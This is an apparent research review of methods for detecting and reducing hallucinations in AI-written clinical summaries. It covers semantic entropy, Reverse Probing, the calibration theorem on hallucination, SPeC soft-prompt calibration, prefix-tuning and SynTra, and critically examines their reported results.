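Semantic entropy is a more careful way to measure agreement, because it ignores differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which an entailment model or a general language model decides. The entropy of the groups is then

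−Σ *p*_i ln *p*_i

where *p*_i is the share of probability in group *i*, or in a simpler version the share of the answers.

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the woman's metformin dose in the invented note, and it words each answer differently. Seven answers mean 500 mg twice a day and three mean 500 mg once a day, so the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61. If all ten answers meant twice a day, it would be 0. An entropy that treated each wording as a different answer would be ln 10 ≈ 2.3 in both cases, so it could not distinguish them.

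Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning. The models answered these questions without a source text. For longer passages, Farquhar and colleagues could not simply regenerate each sentence, because a model may write about a person's family one time and their job the next. Instead, they split the passage into claims, had a model write questions answered by each claim, and sampled new answers to those questions. This would be the natural way to apply the method to a summary, but they tested it on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of little-known people.

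Results on medical questions conflict. Testoni and Calixto found semantic entropy the strongest of the scores they compared, although it required ten answers per question. But *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) reported an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy, and average token entropy did no better. The studies used different models and questions, so a hospital could not assume that its own system would reach 0.79.

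Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, where the model's answer changes from one run to the next. It can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If an AI scribe halved the paracetamol dose in all ten drafts, the semantic entropy would be 0. For such cases, *Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes using the model's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities, so ten answers with the same meaning can still get different confidence scores.

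### Tests on clinical summaries

*Reverse Probing* tests these methods most directly on clinical text. It uses the doctor-written and model-written discharge instructions in which Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators had marked unsupported statements. The team adapted eight existing confidence methods to score every token and added its own, also called Reverse Probing. The table shows AUROCs for two medical models, with 7 and 8 billion weights.

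| Method | Doctor-written summaries | Model-written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.43 and 0.48 | 0.44 and 0.54 |
| Semantic energy | 0.47 and 0.54 | 0.47 and 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 and 0.58 | 0.54 and 0.55 |
| Reverse Probing | 0.89 and 0.88 | 0.88 and 0.94 |

Token entropy was no better than guessing, and none of the other five existing methods scored above 0.72. This is the best evidence that a model's raw confidence is a poor indicator of whether the record supports what it writes.

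Reverse Probing does better partly because it measures how much the source changes the model's predictions. Software feeds the finished summary through a frozen model twice, once with the source and once without it, and compares the probability of each token:

log(probability with the source) − log(probability without it)

Suppose the model gives "metformin" a probability of 0.60 when it has the woman's note and 0.01 when it doesn't. The difference in log probability is ln 60 ≈ 4.1, so the word depends on the note. For "normal" in "Heart sounds normal", the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.88, a difference of about 0.02 in log probability. A plain confidence score would rank "normal" as the safer word, even though almost none of the model's confidence in it comes from the note.

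A small difference doesn't prove that a word is unsupported, because a stock phrase can also be true. The method therefore combines up to several hundred such measurements, including the scores of neighbouring words, and trains a classifier on the annotators' labels to recognise unsupported text. The most useful single measurement was similar to the one above, but compares the model's overall raw scores with and without the source. Because the method uses two passes, it processed 100 summaries in under 20 minutes, while the methods that sample repeatedly took seven to eight hours.

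The AUROCs make the method look more usable than it is, because very few tokens are unsupported. The team prefers AUPRC, which is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all thresholds. In the model-written summaries, 2% of tokens were unsupported, so random flags would score about 0.02. Reverse Probing's best score was 0.31, against 0.21 for the best existing method with the same model, so most flags would still be false. Its advantage was smaller with the two largest models, which had 70 billion weights. It scored 0.19 against 0.18 with one, and 0.21 against 0.17 with the other.

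The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the existing methods. Reverse Probing was trained on labelled examples of the same kind of summary, and most of the other methods were not. For semantic entropy, the team asked the model to explain each sentence ten times and compared the explanations, which is quite different from asking it ten times what the record contains. More importantly, the models tested had not written the summaries. Their probabilities reflect how they respond to someone else's text, so the study can't show how confident a model is when it makes its own mistakes.

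In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) scored models on their own summaries of 3,265 sources, which were online consultations and the findings sections of chest X-ray reports. To compute the score for each token a model writes, software adds up the model's attention to each sentence of the source and records the largest total. If these totals are low across a summary sentence, the model was drawing on no particular part of the source, and the software treats the sentence as a possible hallucination.

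The AUROC was 0.77 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model, but only 0.59 for Qwen3, a general one. A much simpler check, which compares the embedding of each summary sentence with those of the source sentences, did about as well for HuatuoGPT-Vision (0.76) and better for Qwen3 (0.70). An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, supplied the labels, and the team inspected 100 of them by hand.

With HuatuoGPT-Vision, withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of sentences raised the share of fully supported ones from 61.7% to 72.6%. Of every 100 sentences, the software withheld about 16 that lacked full support and 4 that had it, and left in another 22 that lacked it. It withheld so few fully supported sentences because 38% of all the sentences lacked full support. If only 2% had lacked it, withholding 20% of sentences would have meant that at least nine in ten of those withheld were fully supported.

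Yan and colleagues suggest that medical training makes a model's attention more informative. *Reverse Probing*, however, got better results from Mistral, a general model, than from BioMistral, a version of Mistral with further training on medical text. Its explanation is that medical training makes a model more confident about medical statements in general, which hides the difference between supported and unsupported ones. This comparison isolates the effect of medical training better than Yan and colleagues' does, because their two models also differ in other ways. But the two studies measured different signals, and a developer would have to test each model separately.

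### Must a calibrated model hallucinate?

If confidence calibration made hallucination unavoidable, as the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper suggests, it would be a strange thing to want in a medical summary. The theorem is an earlier version of Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays. It also concerns arbitrary facts, such as that a particular person had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. In its simplest form, the theorem gives a lower limit that holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

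hallucination rate ≥ *M* − *C* − 300 × *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

*M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents, *n*. *C* measures how far the model is from calibration. *F* is the number of true statements of this kind, and *H* is the number of plausible false ones.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data is a good estimate of how often new text will contain a fact the model has never seen (the Good–Turing estimate, a classical result in statistics). A calibrated model has to produce unseen statements about as often as real text does. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all the unseen statements it produces are false.

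Suppose that *M* is 20%, *C* is 5%, there are a million false statements for every true one, and the model trained on 10 million documents. The limit is then

0.20 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.0022 ≈ 0.15

At least 15% of the model's statements of this kind would be false, even though everything in its training data was true.

The theorem assumes that the training documents are independent samples of true text, that each contains at most one such fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and none is expected to turn up more often than another. Kalai and Vempala also prove versions with looser forms of these last two conditions. Without the condition on frequency, the term with *F*/*H* has to be multiplied by the number of training documents. In the example, it would grow from 0.0003 to 3,000, and the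 limit would be far below zero. *Innovation* (2026) also points out that this version of the limit becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough.

The word "calibrated" also has a special meaning here. It describes how often the model generates a piece of information compared with how often that information occurs in real text, not whether the model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. A summariser that copied sentences from the record, each with 100% confidence, would have an ECE of 0 and no hallucinations, which is consistent with the theorem.

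Kalai and Vempala do not regard hallucination as inevitable, even for facts recalled from training. Developers can train a model further to hallucinate less, though this makes it somewhat less calibrated. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 became less calibrated after such training. The limit also has little bearing on facts that appear many times in the training data.

As with the birthdays, the limit doesn't apply to a summary whose source contains the fact, because the model can copy it. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why errors about a supplied document must occur, since in principle software could check each statement against the document and remove the unsupported ones. The available checkers are not reliable enough to do this, but their unreliability is not a consequence of calibration.

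The theorem's reasoning comes closer to applying when the source lacks a fact and the model fills it in from general patterns, because most of the specific details the model could add would be wrong.

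## How does soft-prompt calibration work, and what did its test show?

Soft-prompt calibration tries to make a model's summaries depend less on how a user words the instruction. It does not adjust confidence scores. *SPeC* (Chuang, Tang and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) describes the best-known method of this kind and opens with an example of the problem. The findings section of a chest X-ray report recorded that a PICC line, a long tube into a vein, was gone. A Pleurx catheter, which drains fluid from around the lung, was still in place, and there was a pocket of air on the right.

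Flan-T5, a small language model, summarised these findings under two instructions. Under the first, it reported the air pocket and little else. The second asked for the diagnosis, treatment plan and prognosis, and the model wrote "Right pleural opacity concerning for pneumonia. Pleurx catheter has been removed". The findings do not mention pneumonia, and the missing tube was the other one, not the Pleurx catheter.

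So a change of wording can lead to a hallucination, but a model whose summaries never change with the wording would not necessarily hallucinate less.

### Vectors instead of words

The model converts a written instruction into a series of vectors called embeddings, one for each word or piece of a word, so a user can only supply embeddings that belong to real words. A soft prompt is a short series of extra vectors that can take any values. The developer freezes the model's weights, runs the model on examples, and adjusts the vectors until the result improves on a chosen measure. The final vectors usually don't correspond to any readable phrase.

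The method takes little compute because it adjusts few numbers. For example, a soft prompt of 20 vectors with 768 numbers each has only 15,360 in total, while even a small language model has hundreds of millions of weights. The method can also work with few examples. *Extracting Knowledge From Scientific Texts on Patient-Derived Cancer Models* describes soft prompts that help small Llama models find key terms in research abstracts. After training on 129 sentences from 15 abstracts, the smallest model scored 68 out of 100, three points below GPT-4o with a written instruction.

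A soft prompt's effect depends on the measure the developer chooses for training. In the cancer study, people had marked the correct terms, so training adjusted the vectors to produce correct answers, whereas SPeC's training uses no correct answers.

### How SPeC trains its vector

Chuang and colleagues first collected instructions like those that clinicians without training in prompt-writing might use. They asked ChatGPT "What is a good prompt for Clinical Notes Summarization?", starting a new conversation each time, and kept ten of its suggestions. One was "Summarize the following clinical notes." Another listed chronic conditions, medications and allergies as details to include.

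SPeC works with models that have two parts. An encoder converts the input into embeddings, and a decoder writes the summary from them. The team froze both parts and made a trainable copy of the encoder. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The trainable copy converts a fixed phrase, "radiologist describe stable normality and abnormality exam", into a vector. The phrase is the same for every note and every instruction.
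2. The frozen encoder converts a note, together with one of the ten instructions, into an embedding.
3. The software averages the embedding and the vector.
4. The frozen encoder converts the note without any instruction, and training adjusts the copy to bring the average closer to this second embedding.

In plain notation, training minimises

loss = distance(*n*, (*p* + *s*) / 2)

Here *n* is the embedding of the note alone, *p* is the embedding of the note with an instruction, and *s* is the vector from the fixed phrase. The distance can be any measure of how far apart two embeddings are. The team used mean squared error for Flan-T5 and cross-entropy for the other models.

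Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but one dimension is enough to show what this training can do. Suppose a note alone has the value 10. Adding instruction A moves it to 14, and instruction B moves it to 12. With squared error, the best value for *s* is 7. The averages are then (14 + 7) / 2 = 10.5 and (12 + 7) / 2 = 9.5, both close to 10.

The two instructions were 2 apart before and are now 1 apart, which looks like success. But any other value of *s* would also have left them 1 apart, because *s* appears in both averages and cancels out of the difference:

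(*p*_A + *s*) / 2 − (*p*_B + *s*) / 2 = (*p*_A − *p*_B) / 2

The averaging halves the gap between instructions. Training can't narrow it further because it only corrects the shift that instructions cause on average. This is a surprising choice for a method meant to make different instructions produce similar results.

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) train a soft prompt with a more direct objective, which is to make the model's internal representations of equivalent instructions more similar. They report that this consistently makes models less sensitive to wording, but they tested it on question answering and classification, where each answer is short and either right or wrong.

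When SPeC summarises a new note, the frozen decoder turns the trained soft-prompt vector into ordinary text, and the software adds this text to the instruction and the note. SPeC doesn't average anything at this stage. The added text is the same for every input, so a smaller share of the input changes when a user rewords the instruction. This may be the main reason the results vary less.

The loss doesn't measure whether the note supports the summary. Chuang and colleagues call the average the embedding of the "summarization output", but the decoder hasn't written anything when the average is computed. Bringing the average closer to the note only makes two versions of the input more alike. This doesn't ensure a faithful summary, because a model can misread a note even when it comes with no instruction. The loss would not rise if the trained vector led the model to invent more diagnoses.

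### The test on chest X-ray reports

Chuang and colleagues tested SPeC on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays and their reports from a Boston hospital. They used three small models, Flan-T5, BART and Pegasus, each of which had to write a report's impression section from its findings section. The team used 91,544 reports for training and 200 for testing, and compared the models' impressions with the radiologists' own using ROUGE, the word-overlap score. The table shows the mean score across the ten instructions, followed by the standard deviation (±), which measures how much the score varied between instructions.

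| Model and input | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, base model | 0.5071 | 0.3577 | 0.4798 |
| Flan-T5, ten instructions | 0.5273 ± 0.0081 | 0.3943 ± 0.0080 | 0.4986 ± 0.0079 |
| Flan-T5, ten instructions and SPeC | 0.5253 ± 0.0050 | 0.3928 ± 0.0049 | 0.4973 ± 0.0045 |
| BART, base model | 0.5524 | 0.4244 | 0.5341 |
| BART, ten instructions | 0.5717 ± 0.0129 | 0.4493 ± 0.0132 | 0.5509 ± 0.0118 |
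| BART, ten instructions and SPeC | 0.5636 ± 0.0078 | 0.4341 ± 0.0085 | 0.5429 ± 0.0076 |
| Pegasus, base model | 0.5503 | 0.4166 | 0.5363 |
| Pegasus, ten instructions | 0.5677 ± 0.0073 | 0.4441 ± 0.0065 | 0.5493 ± 0.0069 |
| Pegasus, ten instructions and SPeC | 0.5729 ± 0.0053 | 0.4432 ± 0.0058 | 0.5509 ± 0.0056 |

The standard deviation fell in all nine comparisons. The largest fall was in Flan-T5's ROUGE-L, from 0.0079 to 0.0045, which the team reports as 43.1%. The mean for that score hardly changed, from 0.4986 to 0.4973. The smallest fall was 10.8%, in Pegasus's ROUGE-2.

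The variation was small to begin with. Flan-T5's spread of 0.0079 was 1.6% of the mean, so a user who chose a poor instruction lost very little by this measure. Ten instructions also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the two sets of ten scores were independent, a change in spread as large as Flan-T5's would occur by chance about 11% of the time. But they aren't independent, because the same instructions and reports produced both sets, and all three models changed in the same direction. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

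According to the abstract, SPeC also "bolsters performance". This is true in comparison with the base models. But compared with the same ten instructions without SPeC, seven of the nine means fell. The loss was largest for BART, and it matters for the users SPeC should help most. An instruction one standard deviation below BART's average would have a ROUGE-L score of

0.5509 − 0.0118 = 0.5391 without SPeC

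0.5429 − 0.0076 = 0.5353 with SPeC

So a user whose instruction happened to work fairly poorly would still have done slightly better without SPeC. The results with and without SPeC would have been equal only for an instruction almost two standard deviations below average. By the same calculation, a user of Flan-T5 or Pegasus with a similarly poor instruction would have done better with SPeC.

The team also tried replacing the fixed phrase about a radiologist with strings such as "##1" that are not in Flan-T5's vocabulary. The ROUGE-L standard deviation rose from 0.0045 to 0.0066, and the mean fell from 0.4973 to 0.4890. Chuang and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a phrase from the model's vocabulary.

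However, even the meaningless strings reduced the spread by 16%, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from adding anything constant to the input. The phrase about a radiologist also identifies the type of document, which most of the ten instructions don't do. The team would need to compare SPeC with the same phrase added as plain text to find out how much the training contributes, but their published comparisons don't include this.

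Chuang and colleagues call the soft prompt encoder "zero-shot" because its training uses no reference summaries. The term is accurate for the encoder, but the team had already fine-tuned all three base models on MIMIC-CXR, in which the radiologists' impressions are the reference summaries. A hospital without a large collection of findings and impressions could still train the vector, but it wouldn't have the fine-tuned models that produced these scores. Those models may also have learned to invent comparisons with earlier scans, as the models in Kang and colleagues' study did.

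### Stable scores and false statements

The team measured ROUGE and did not count hallucinations. They printed six summaries that Flan-T5 wrote of one report, using three of the ten instructions, each with and without SPeC. The report's findings described mild pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) that was unchanged from four hours earlier. The heart was at the upper end of normal size. Calcium deposits made it harder to check for pneumonia, but there was no focal consolidation, a dense patch that can indicate pneumonia. The radiologist's impression was "Unchanged, mild pulmonary edema. No radiographic evidence pneumonia."

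The paper gives no scores for the individual summaries. The ROUGE-1 column below applies the usual formula to the text as printed.

| Instruction | Flan-T5's summary | ROUGE-1 | Agreement with the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, without SPeC | "Mild pulmonary edema is unchanged" | 0.62 | Faithful |
| 2, without SPeC | "Mild congestive heart failure." | 0.17 | Adds a diagnosis |
| 3, without SPeC | "Mild pulmonary edema is unchanged. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumonia." | 0.71 | Wrong: cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart |
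| 1, with SPeC | Edema unchanged, no consolidation, calcium deposits | 0.56 | Faithful |
| 2, with SPeC | Edema unchanged, little or no fluid around the lung, calcium deposits that limit the check for pneumonia | 0.42 | Faithful |
| 3, with SPeC | "Mild pulmonary edema, slightly improved compared to the prior exam." | 0.33 | Wrong: the edema was unchanged |

Chuang and colleagues present this case as evidence that incorrect summaries may occur without SPeC. Under the second instruction, SPeC helped by replacing an unsupported diagnosis with an accurate account of the findings. Under the third, it removed the mention of an enlarged heart but replaced a correct statement about the edema with the false statement that it had "slightly improved". A doctor treating the edema could read that as a sign that the treatment was working.

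Much as in the main test, the scores in this example are closer together with SPeC, ranging from 0.33 to 0.56 instead of from 0.17 to 0.71, and their mean is slightly lower. But the summary with the enlarged heart has the highest score. The faithful summary under the second instruction scores only 0.42, because it includes details from the findings that the radiologist left out of the impression. A smaller spread in these scores is therefore weak evidence about hallucinations, and one report that the team selected isn't enough to show whether SPeC causes more or fewer of them.

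A system can produce stable summaries and still hallucinate often. In an invented example, two systems each summarise 100 records under ten differently worded instructions. System A writes the same summary of a given record whatever the wording, and 20 of its 100 summaries contain a hallucination. System B hallucinates in 2% of summaries under its best instruction, 20% under its worst and 11% on average. System A is perfectly stable but does no better than System B under any instruction. A method that turned B into A would eliminate the variability but nearly double the number of summaries with hallucinations.

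Greater stability could also make errors harder to find. Semantic entropy already misses errors that a model repeats every time, and a clinician who reworded the request to get a second summary would miss them too.

Making the summaries more alike could instead remove some errors, because each instruction might cause its own occasional errors while the model gets the same facts right under most of the others. To find out, researchers would have to count hallucinations and omissions in summaries of the same reports with and without SPeC.

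### Averages can hide unstable summaries

SPeC's test is also a limited measure of stability, because it compares instructions by their average scores over 200 reports. Two instructions can have the same average and still produce very different summaries of the same report. Suppose one instruction scores 0.8 on the first report and 0.2 on the second, and another scores 0.2 and 0.8. Both average 0.5, so the spread between them is zero.

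Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how much this matters in four models on general language tasks. On average, 54% of the variation in scores on individual examples came from the interaction between wording and example, meaning that a wording that worked well for one example often worked badly for another. Averaging over many examples cancels most of these differences, so a study like SPeC's could miss more than half of the variation.

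Medical studies have found the same pattern. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost (2026)* describes four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on average accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of the answers. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a model classified the same 408 items three times with the same input. The overall scores were similar, but any two runs disagreed on 3% to 5% of the items.

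A doctor reading one patient's summary is affected by how much that summary could vary, regardless of the average over 200 others. Chuang and colleagues could have measured this variation by comparing the ten summaries of each report with each other.

### Does wording still matter for current models?

The models in SPeC's test were small by 2023 standards, and Flan-T5 was known to be sensitive to the wording of instructions. Sun and colleagues had 36 graduate students write new instructions for standard test questions and compared them with instructions that the models had seen in training. Average accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with the new instructions, depending on the model. In one experiment, the largest Flan-T5 model did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct one it had never seen.

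Some of the sensitivity to prompt wording reported in such studies comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. They scored the answers first with rigid methods, such as word overlap or the probability of each answer option, and then with an LLM judge that checked whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the 12 prompts fell from 0.28 with rigid scoring to 0.005 with the LLM judge.

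ROUGE penalises a paraphrase even if a doctor would learn the same thing from it. Some of the variation that SPeC removed may therefore have been differences in wording, and removing those would have made the phrasing more uniform with little effect on the content.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording may come more from the scoring than from a flaw in the models, but their human check supports a weaker conclusion. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 prompts or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, they were right under some prompts and wrong under others. This mixed share was 34% for questions about long stories, the task most like summarising a record.

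The strongest models seem more stable. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models (2026)* compared models' decisions about medical images and patient histories under differently worded prompts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5 scored 0.947 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.964, while weaker open models changed their decisions much more often. *A reproducible optimisation protocol for calibrating prompt-based large language model workflows* uses "calibration" in another sense, to mean systematically improving a prompt, and also suggests that the largest commercial models may need less of it. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro is its developer's latest model, so current models may be more stable still.

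But wording that suggests an answer can still influence a model. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments. The questions in each pair came with the same evidence and differed only in wording, such as whether they were positive or negative about the treatment. This difference could systematically shift the models' answers.

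An instruction to summarise can be leading in a similar way. One of SPeC's ten instructions asks for a treatment plan and prognosis, but the findings section of an X-ray report normally contains neither. The ten instructions therefore don't all ask for the same thing. If a user asks for a treatment plan that isn't in the source, a good system should leave it out or point out that it is missing, and this would rightly differ from its response to "Summarize the following clinical notes."

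There is much less evidence on summaries themselves. In *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2 (2026)*, a team had a model summarise clinical trial reports and then used the summaries to judge whether statements about the trials were true. Rewording the request for a summary made no substantial difference to the final results, but missing information in the summaries remained a major source of errors. The team measured only the final answers, so different wordings may still have produced different omissions.

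### The same instruction, several times

Summaries can also vary when the instruction stays the same, as they did for most of the 12 models Carandang and colleagues tested. They did not test reworded prompts and left that comparison to future work.

The notes had similar meanings even when their wording varied. For every model, the typical BERTScore between two notes on the same consultation was at least 96 out of 100. But two long notes that differed only in a drug dose would also score very high, so a score of 96 doesn't rule out important differences.

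*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) checked individual facts and found far less consistency. The researchers staged 14 consultations with trained actors and had GPT-4 write three SOAP notes from each transcript under the same instruction. Two raters compared each note with a checklist of the facts it should contain. On average, 53% of the facts were correct in all three notes, nearly 30% were correct in only one or two, and about 17% were missing or wrong in all three.

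Making GPT-4 perfectly consistent could have helped only with the middle group, not the 17%, and only if the model then consistently gave the correct version. Omissions made up 86% of the errors, added information 10.5%, and incorrect facts 3.2%, so much of the inconsistency was in which facts the model left out.

Kernberg and colleagues' figures may not reflect how GPT-4 would behave in a finished product. They used a one-line instruction and the ordinary chat version, without the settings that Carandang and colleagues used to make the output more repeatable. They also requested the three notes one after another in the same conversation, so GPT-4's input for the later notes included the earlier ones. But the more recent Epic tool was also inconsistent when it summarised the same hospital stay twice, so run-to-run variation has not disappeared from real products.

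### The case for SPeC

SPeC addresses the practical problem that clinicians have little time to experiment with prompts and may ask for the same summary in different words. If the wording makes little difference, a hospital can test a tool with one prompt and expect similar results with others. This would be useful even if the hallucination rate stayed the same, because the hospital would at least know the rate.

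Chuang and colleagues claim that SPeC lowers variability, but not that it reduces hallucinations. They recommend that trained doctors check the summaries, and they acknowledge that they tested SPeC only on radiology reports, which are short and follow a standard format. *Prospects for AI clinical summarization to reduce the burden of patient chart review*, a review article, calls SPeC "a breakthrough" and describes the stability it provides as critical for clinical accuracy, although the SPeC study measured quality only with ROUGE.

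The problem is also smaller in products where the developer writes the instruction. Doctors who use an ambient scribe may only choose a template and press a button, so they have no wording to vary. SPeC would be more useful in a general chat tool, where staff write their own requests.

SPeC appears to have no independent replication or direct successor. Sadrieh's review of earlier remedies for sensitivity to wording covers methods that adjust the model's output, search for better prompts, combine answers from several prompts or train the model on many wordings, but it doesn't mention SPeC. One technical obstacle is that SPeC needs a separate encoder, which most current chat models don't have. Another is that training the vector requires access to the model's embeddings, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to users of their main models.

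Sadrieh's method changes the model's weights instead. When a model trains on several wordings of the same task, each wording pushes the weights in a somewhat different direction. For 57% of the weights, at least two wordings push in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the pushes, so some cancel out. Sadrieh's method resolves these conflicts before updating the weights, for example by keeping only the pushes that agree with the majority. In fully fine-tuned models, this nearly halved the variation on individual examples with little loss of accuracy. The tasks were not medical summaries, and the study doesn't show whether the method would affect hallucinations.

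A hospital with a fixed task may not need either method, because it can keep using its best instruction. If the ten Flan-T5 scores in SPeC's test roughly follow a bell curve, the best instruction would have a ROUGE-L score of about 0.511, compared with SPeC's average of 0.497. However, ROUGE would be a poor basis for choosing the instruction.

*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* first used a prompt without examples, and GPT-4o often described events from earlier hospital visits as part of the current one. After reading the output, the team improved the prompt by adding examples. SPeC could not have identified this error, because its training never compares a summary with the patient's record.

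In *Prevalent knowledge omissions*, researchers wrote corrective prompts for models that rewrite medical texts for patients. The prompts addressed the distortions the team had already found and instructed the models to follow the relevant knowledge in the source, but they brought only limited improvement.

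## Can a learned prompt be trained to reduce hallucination directly?

SPeC's training doesn't use the summaries the model writes, so it can't favour faithful ones. Other methods also freeze the model's weights and train a few vectors, but they adjust the vectors to make particular outputs more or less likely. Their effect on hallucination depends on which outputs the developer chooses.

### Training vectors on the output

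The first layer of a language model turns the embeddings of the text into new vectors, the next layer works on those, and the last one produces the probabilities for the next word. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) places extra vectors, called the prefix, in front of the text at every layer. Training uses the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning but changes only the prefix.

SPeC instead computes its vector with an encoder. The prefix-tuning loss would rise if the vectors shifted probability from the words of the reference summary to an invented diagnosis, whereas SPeC's loss would not.

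A simpler variant trains vectors only at the input. In Li and Liang's test on restaurant descriptions, it scored 62.2 on BLEU, another measure of word overlap, compared with 69.7 for the full prefix. On summaries of news articles, the full prefix had a slightly lower ROUGE-L score than fine-tuning the whole model (36.05 against 37.25). But when Li and Liang trained on news and tested on sport, the prefix scored higher (31.51 against 30.26). Keeping the model's weights fixed may help it handle material unlike its training examples.

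*RadAdapt* (2023) compared AI-written summaries of radiology reports with reference summaries. Prefix-tuning scored much better than written prompts, and training small additions to the weights scored better still.

In *Automatic Summarization of Doctor-Patient Encounter Dialogues Using Large Language Model*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2024) at the University of Florida applied the input-only variant to their own medical model, GatorTronGPT. They trained 128 vectors on 1,201 short dialogues paired with sections of clinical notes. On 400 test dialogues, the GatorTronGPT version with 20 billion weights scored 0.363 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.343 for T5-Large, an older model that they fine-tuned in full. T5-Large has only 770 million weights, so model size could explain the difference.

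The team measured ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore but not faithfulness, and acknowledged that such scores may not match human judgment. Training a prompt on reference notes also carries the same risk as fine-tuning on them, because the notes may contain details missing from the dialogues.

The group came closer to measuring faithfulness in a competition to write two sections of discharge summaries. In *UF-HOBI at "Discharge Me!"* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), they compared soft prompts with full fine-tuning on two scores intended to reflect factual correctness. Soft prompts did better on both scores, for both model sizes and both kinds of input tested. On AlignScore, one of the two scores, the best system got 0.284 with a soft prompt and 0.250 with fine-tuning.

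Clinicians then rated the six best entries. *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Florida system's hospital courses came second for correctness (3.36 out of 5) but fourth for completeness (2.48). Its discharge instructions came fifth on both. The correctness rating reflected how likely a mistake was to affect later care, so it can't be converted into a hallucination rate.

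The clinicians saw each text beside the doctor's own version and could open the full discharge summary. The record matters in one of the team's published examples, where the doctor's instructions give a headache and nausea as the reasons for admission, while the model's give nausea and vomiting. If the record mentions vomiting, the model's sentence is faithful even though it differs from the doctor's.

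### SynTra: practising on lists of names

Training directly against hallucination requires checking an enormous number of outputs, and checking medical reports is slow and expensive. Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* by training on an artificial task whose outputs software can check. Their method, SynTra, then applies the trained vectors to real tasks.

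In the artificial task, the model receives a list of 100 random names and has to write down the first five whose first name starts with a given letter, such as E, in the order they appear. Any name that isn't on the list is a hallucination, and a simple text search will find it. The two models in the study, Orca and Vicuna, gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time, and fewer than 17% of their answers contained only names from the list. The team had also tried asking models to reverse the words of a sentence or interleave two sentences. The models did badly on those tasks too, but their mistakes didn't resemble hallucinations.

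SynTra adds ten trainable vectors (51,200 numbers in total) to the system message, the general instructions that come before a user's request. The written part of the message already included an instruction to answer "using only the provided context". The untrained models received it too, so any improvement over them was in addition to any effect of that instruction.

Training combines two losses in equal parts:

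loss = ½ × names loss + ½ × change loss

The names loss falls as the model gives the correct list a higher probability. The change loss compares the model's probabilities with and without the vectors on 50,000 ordinary questions about short passages, and rises as the difference grows.

The change loss is meant to keep the vectors from learning accidental features of the names task. For instance, correct lists of names contain no line breaks, so the vectors could discourage line breaks everywhere, including in a clinical report with four headed sections. Training Vicuna's vectors on names alone reduced the share of its clinical reports with a line break from 83% to 29%. Adding the change loss raised it to 57%.

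The medical test used ACI-Bench, a set of 207 doctor-patient dialogues. The models wrote a clinical report from each dialogue. The table gives the share of reports in which GPT-4, acting as the judge, found anything unsupported.

| Training | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 50.2% |
| Learned vectors, names only | 44.8% | 83.1% |
| Learned vectors, both losses | 28.6% | 42.3% |
| Whole model, names only | 45.4% | 66.3% |
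| Whole model, both losses | 47.0% | 50.5% |

For Orca, the full method reduced the number of reports with a hallucination from about 97 to 59, a difference of almost four standard errors that is very unlikely to be chance. Vicuna's improvement of about 16 reports is only 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 11% of the time. The team chose the training settings using Orca and reused them for Vicuna, which may have limited Vicuna's improvement.

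The effects on the two non-medical tasks were smaller and less consistent. In answers based on search results, the learned vectors reduced hallucination from 12.2% to 10.5% for Orca and from 26.2% to 24.6% for Vicuna. In meeting summaries, Orca's rate fell from 18.1% to 15.8%, but Vicuna's rose from 31.4% to 33.3%.

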